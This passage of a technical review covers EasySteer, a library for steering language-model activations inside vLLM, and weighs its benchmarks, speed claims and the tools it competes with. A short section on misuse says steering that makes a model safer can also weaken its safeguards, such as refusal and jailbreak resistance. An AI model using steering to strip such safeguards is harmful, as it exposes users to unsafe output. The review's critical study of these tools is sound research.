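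The *VERS* results fit this explanation. That method also adds a fixed vector at blank lines. In one of its development runs, only 0.75% of unsteered outputs reached the limit, so there were few unfinished answers for steering to help complete, and accuracy didn't rise. On Qwen3-1.7B, *VERS* cut tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy, while on MATH500 it cut tokens by 31.3% and lost 3.05 points. On competition problems it lost 3 to 7 points at every model size tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

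A fixed vector that suppresses useless self-checks tends to suppress useful ones too. *VERS* had the model give its current answer before and after each of 43,539 stretches of self-checking. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41.4% left a right answer unchanged and 55.6% left a wrong answer wrong. Much of this text could therefore be cut, but a vector made from useful checks and one made from useless checks had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so pushing against one also pushes against the other.

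The *VERS* experiments tested a classifier that switched steering off when a useful check seemed likely to start. Steering with the classifier reached 86.75% accuracy and saved 20.1% of tokens, while switching steering off at random, about as often, reached 87.75% and saved 29.5%. The accuracy difference was within the margin of error, but the classifier clearly saved fewer tokens. EasySteer's precise triggers make an experiment like this easy to run, but users still have to find a good rule for when to steer.

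### The library and the web demonstration

EasySteer comes with ready-made vectors and worked examples in eight domains:

- **Safety:** refusal, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and toxic language.
- **Reasoning:** the style and length of a model's thinking.
- **Knowledge:** changing or removing facts.
- **Truthfulness:** uncertainty, hallucination and factual accuracy, the subject of the TruthfulQA test.
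- **Language:** the choice of human language, and also code, format and sentence structure.
- **Sentiment:** emotional tone.
- **Personality:** character traits, values and role-play.
- **Style:** creative and personalised writing.

The examples cover every step from preparing data to applying the vector. Xu and colleagues show one before-and-after output for each domain. In the knowledge example, a steered model gives Paris as the capital of the UK. In the truthfulness example, the prompt is a question about who coached LeBron James when he won his first MVP award "in 2006". The unsteered model's answer leaves the date uncorrected, while the steered model's answer corrects it to 2009.

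The sentiment prompt asks the model to comfort someone whose dog has died. With a happiness vector applied, the model begins with sympathy and then calls the loss "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector changed the tone but also made the reply absurd.

These eight outputs are chosen illustrations, not measurements, so they can't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that EasySteer can achieve "precise behavioral control". The Paris example doesn't show whether the model would also say that Big Ben is in Paris, or that Paris is the capital of Spain. Testing an edited fact properly requires asking the model many related and unrelated questions.

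The web demonstration lets people try all this without writing code. One page runs a prompt with one or more vectors, shows the steered and unsteered replies side by side, and lets users explore sparse autoencoder features. On other pages, users can have a longer chat, make vectors from contrasting texts, and train steering functions. The interface is in English and Chinese.

### Misuse and the conditions of use

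Steering methods that make a model safer can also weaken its safeguards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say EasySteer is for safety research, not for getting around safeguards. They also ask for research-only use, disclosure to end users, and compliance with ethical guidelines and the law, but the software cannot enforce any of these conditions.

How much risk EasySteer adds is debatable. It works only on models whose weights the user already has, and that user could instead fine-tune the model or steer it with an older tool, but EasySteer makes the job faster and easier. Xu and colleagues present it as a benefit that people without specialist training can use EasySteer, but people with bad intentions can use it just as easily.

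### Use by other researchers

There is little evidence so far that other groups rely on EasySteer. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which presents another steering toolkit, lists it among the available libraries but doesn't report using it. Blum and colleagues ran EasySteer, but as a baseline for their own system. The *VERS* experiments needed the kind of blank-line steering that EasySteer offers, but they used a purpose-built vLLM hook, even though EasySteer had been out for more than a year.

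## How fast EasySteer is, and where the speed comes from

Xu and colleagues timed EasySteer, repeng, pyreft and EasyEdit2 on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smaller of the two models in the SEAL test, on problems from MATH. Each tool steered all 28 layers at every generated token.

The steering vectors contained only zeros. Adding zeros takes as much computation as adding any other numbers but doesn't change the text, so no tool could appear slow just because its vector made the model write more.

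The researchers timed single requests and batches, with answers limited to 128 or 2,048 tokens. For batches, EasySteer used vLLM's continuous batching, while repeng and pyreft used the largest fixed batches that fit in memory (64 requests for repeng and 256 for pyreft). EasyEdit2 could not process batches.

### Two versions of the speedup

The paper's headline speedup comes from batches with the longer limit. These are the throughputs in its two versions, in tokens per second:

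| Tool | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| repeng | 317 | 317 |
| pyreft | 653 | 653 |
| EasySteer | 3,619 | 7,074 |
| EasySteer's speedup | 5.5–11.4× | 10.8–22.3× |

EasySteer's throughput nearly doubled while the other tools' figures stayed the same, so Xu and colleagues probably reran only EasySteer. They don't explain the increase. It may come from a newer version of vLLM, since EasySteer's later code is in a repository called EasySteer-vllm-v1, and V1 is the name of vLLM's redesigned engine. If so, the March 2026 speedup is based on comparing a newer EasySteer with older timings of the other tools.

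The speedup also depends on answer length. With the 128-token limit, EasySteer was 6.2 times as fast as pyreft and 14.1 times as fast as repeng in the March 2026 figures.

### Most of the speedup comes from batching

EasySteer has a much smaller lead when the model handles one request at a time. These figures, in tokens per second, are from the March 2026 version with the 2,048-token limit:

| Tool | One request | Batch | Gain from batching |
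|---|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit2 | 33.9 | not supported | – |
| repeng | 34.7 | 317 | 9× |
| pyreft | 27.9 | 653 | 23× |
| EasySteer | 56.8 | 7,074 | 124× |
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 7,563 | 111× |

On single requests, EasySteer is only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the other tools. With batching, it is 22.3 times as fast as repeng, up from 1.64 times on single requests, because batching speeds up EasySteer 13.6 times as much as it does repeng.

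Unsteered vLLM is 24 times as fast as repeng and almost 12 times as fast as pyreft. Any tool that steers inside vLLM without slowing it much would therefore get a similar speedup. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* already got much of this benefit by using plain forward hooks in vLLM.

Continuous batching explains only part of the gap. It fills the places that a fixed batch leaves empty when some requests finish before the longest answer is done. The average answer here had about 1,550 tokens (throughput multiplied by the average time per answer). If every fixed batch ran to the 2,048-token limit, about a quarter of its places were empty on average, so filling them would account for a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The rest must come from how many requests vLLM runs at once and how quickly it completes each step, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

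The batch sizes also explain why repeng had half of pyreft's throughput in batches, even though it was faster on single requests. It ran out of memory much sooner, so it could run only a quarter as many requests at once. Both tools run the same model on Transformers, and Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference in memory use. The upper end of their speedup range depends on that memory limit.

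### What steering costs

The cost of steering is a separate matter from the speed of the engine. This table gives EasySteer's throughput as a share of unsteered vLLM's, again from March 2026:

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 89% | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 79% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
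| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 66% | 77% | 81% | 91% |

The paper's introduction says EasySteer keeps 81–91% of its speed with several vectors, but doesn't say that this range applies only to batches. For single requests the range is 66–77%. Xu and colleagues call the overhead "consistently modest", which is fair for batches but understates the slowdown for single requests, where EasySteer can lose about a third of its speed.

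For a single long answer, steering all the layers adds about 2.9 milliseconds per token. In a batch, it adds about 0.009 milliseconds per token because hundreds of requests share the same forward pass.

Most of that 2.9 milliseconds seems to be a fixed overhead from switching steering on, rather than time spent adding vectors. Steering one layer adds 2.3 milliseconds per token, and steering the other 27 as well adds only about 0.5 more. The overhead perhaps comes from preparing the token information that triggers need. The split isn't exact, because the extra layers add more time on short answers.

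These percentages matter most to people who already use vLLM and want to know how much steering would slow it down. Whether the percentages measure that slowdown depends on how Xu and colleagues ran vLLM without steering.

### Did the baseline use CUDA graphs?

Xu and colleagues turn CUDA graphs off in their sample program, but they don't say whether they also turned them off for the unsteered baseline. If they did, the benchmark measures how much steering slows down an engine that they had already slowed down.

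CUDA graphs help most while a model is generating text. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making model outputs reproducible, explains why. Each active request contributes one token per forward pass, so the GPU runs many short kernels, and launching them separately takes a large share of the time. Batch sizes also stay within a narrow range, so the engine can record graphs for a few sizes and pad each batch to fit, for example by running 31 tokens through a graph made for 32. Prompts vary much more in length, so engines commonly process them in eager mode.

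The gain from CUDA graphs depends on the hardware. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports a test of Qwen-2.5-7B, serving a single request, that changed only whether CUDA graphs were used. On an H100, a fast data-centre GPU, they cut the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a 1.26x speedup. On the slower L4, the speedup was only 1.03x because reading data from memory took up most of the time.

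A rough calculation suggests that the EasySteer baseline ran in eager mode. To generate one token for one request, the GPU has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 GB at two bytes each, and an A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so each token should take about 4 milliseconds. The unsteered baseline took 14.7 milliseconds. Eager mode launches kernels one by one, which would explain much of the difference, though a slow CPU or some other setting could also contribute.

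The choice of baseline can matter a lot. With all the layers steered in eager mode, EasySteer took 17.6 milliseconds per token. If CUDA graphs would have cut the unsteered time to 6 milliseconds, which is only a guess, EasySteer would keep 34% of vLLM's normal single-request speed, compared with the 84% in the table.

None of this affects the 10.8–22.3× claim, which compares EasySteer directly with pyreft and repeng.

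### The Technion measurements

In their paper on OrigaMI, first released in July 2026 and since revised, Blum and colleagues measured EasySteer against vLLM with CUDA graphs enabled. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct split across two A100 GPUs and sent 250 prompts at once to keep the engine full. Each request had 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens. They ran each configuration ten times and discarded the first three runs as warm-up.

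In tests on four methods, EasySteer's general mode, which uses eager execution, increased the average gap between successive tokens by 148–510% (to 2.5 to 6.1 times as long) and reduced throughput by 56–82%. The methods were steering refusal with a single direction, SEAL, conditional refusal, and a fact-editing method called SAKE. With OrigaMI, the gap grew by at most 8% and throughput fell by at most 6%.

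These losses are far larger than the ones Xu and colleagues report, but the Technion figures include the slowdown from losing CUDA graphs as well as from steering. The two experiments also used different models, GPUs and steering methods. Blum and colleagues don't report an unsteered run in eager mode on the same machines for EasySteer, which would show how much of the slowdown came from steering and how much from losing CUDA graphs.

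EasySteer's newer CUDA graph mode did much better. It has two ways of running, and the choice depends on the kind of steering:

| EasySteer mode | What it runs | Cost compared with unsteered vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | all of EasySteer's methods | 56–82% lower throughput in the four tests |
| Split graph | some more complex steering | up to 39% lower throughput |
| Full graph | simple steering with one vector | close to OrigaMI's 0.5–5.6% overhead |

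In the split mode, the GPU replays part of the recorded graph, stops while Python runs the steering code, and then replays the next part. These stops increased the wait for the first token by up to 59% and the average gap between tokens by up to 68%.

The full-graph mode avoids the stops by including steering in the recording. OrigaMI shows how this can work even when users want different steering. Before each forward pass, it writes a table to a fixed place in GPU memory, with a switch for each combination of request and steering method. The recorded kernels read the table and apply only the steering that is switched on. The table's contents can change between passes without a new recording because its address stays the same.

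EasySteer may give up some of that flexibility in its fast mode. The code change that added it is titled "Server-level steering with cuda graphs", which suggests that the whole server shares one steering setting.

Blum and colleagues compare EasySteer with their own system, OrigaMI, and several of their tests use features that OrigaMI was designed to run quickly. But they also found that EasySteer matched OrigaMI on simple steering, and I would give that result more weight because it doesn't favor their system.

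According to the OrigaMI abstract, its overheads are up to two orders of magnitude lower than those of existing frameworks. Overhead is only the time that steering adds, so the gain in overall speed is much smaller. When steering one layer, for example, NNsight increased the time between tokens by 154% and OrigaMI by 1.2%. OrigaMI's overhead was about 128 times smaller, but it generated text about 2.5 times as fast.

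EasySteer's speed now depends heavily on the steering method. A single fixed vector can run at nearly full speed. Conditional refusal still needs eager mode, and SEAL uses three vectors and a token trigger, which full-graph mode is not known to support.

### Other tools that work inside vLLM

Several other projects now read or steer activations inside vLLM, so EasySteer's choice of engine is less distinctive than it was in September 2025.

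IBM's vLLM Hook v1, from November 2026, can steer chosen layers and save hidden states, as well as the queries and keys that attention compares. It builds these operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. Users can change the steering vector, strength and layers for each request. Ko and colleagues say this adds "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figures.

vLLM already has a way to export hidden states for users who only want to read activations. The project page for an earlier version, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, compares the plug-in with this built-in method. The built-in method requires loading a draft model, a small model that normally proposes tokens for the main one to check, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. When a user needs only the last token's hidden state, the plug-in is faster, and its delay doesn't grow with prompt length.

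Yu and colleagues built a system for reading activations without steering them. It adds an operation to the model that copies the activation to a separate area of GPU memory, while the model continues computing with the original. PyTorch's compiler can treat this operation like any other. In their test on Qwen3-0.6B, most copying points left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. A few caused small rounding differences by preventing the compiler from merging neighbouring operations.

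vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in released through the UK government's GitHub account, reads and steers hidden states using PyTorch hooks. It can apply different operations to different requests in the same batch, and it can split large models across several machines. Its developers have run it on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters.

vLLM-Lens is another vLLM-based tool. Its developers timed it on 1,000 prompts with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B, saving activations from one layer. It was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and about 20% slower than plain vLLM, though the developers caution that they had tuned it on the same computing cluster. The test did not involve steering or include EasySteer, so it doesn't show whether EasySteer or vLLM-Lens is faster.

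EasyEdit2 has also been adding vLLM support. By March 2026, when the second version of the EasySteer paper came out, EasyEdit2's project page, zjunlp's *An Easy-to-use Steering Framework for Editing Large Language Models*, listed six methods that could use vLLM to make steering vectors, but only CAA could use it to apply them. The project announced wider vLLM support in July 2026. Xu and colleagues' timings don't cover EasyEdit2 running on vLLM, and the project page gives no speed figures.
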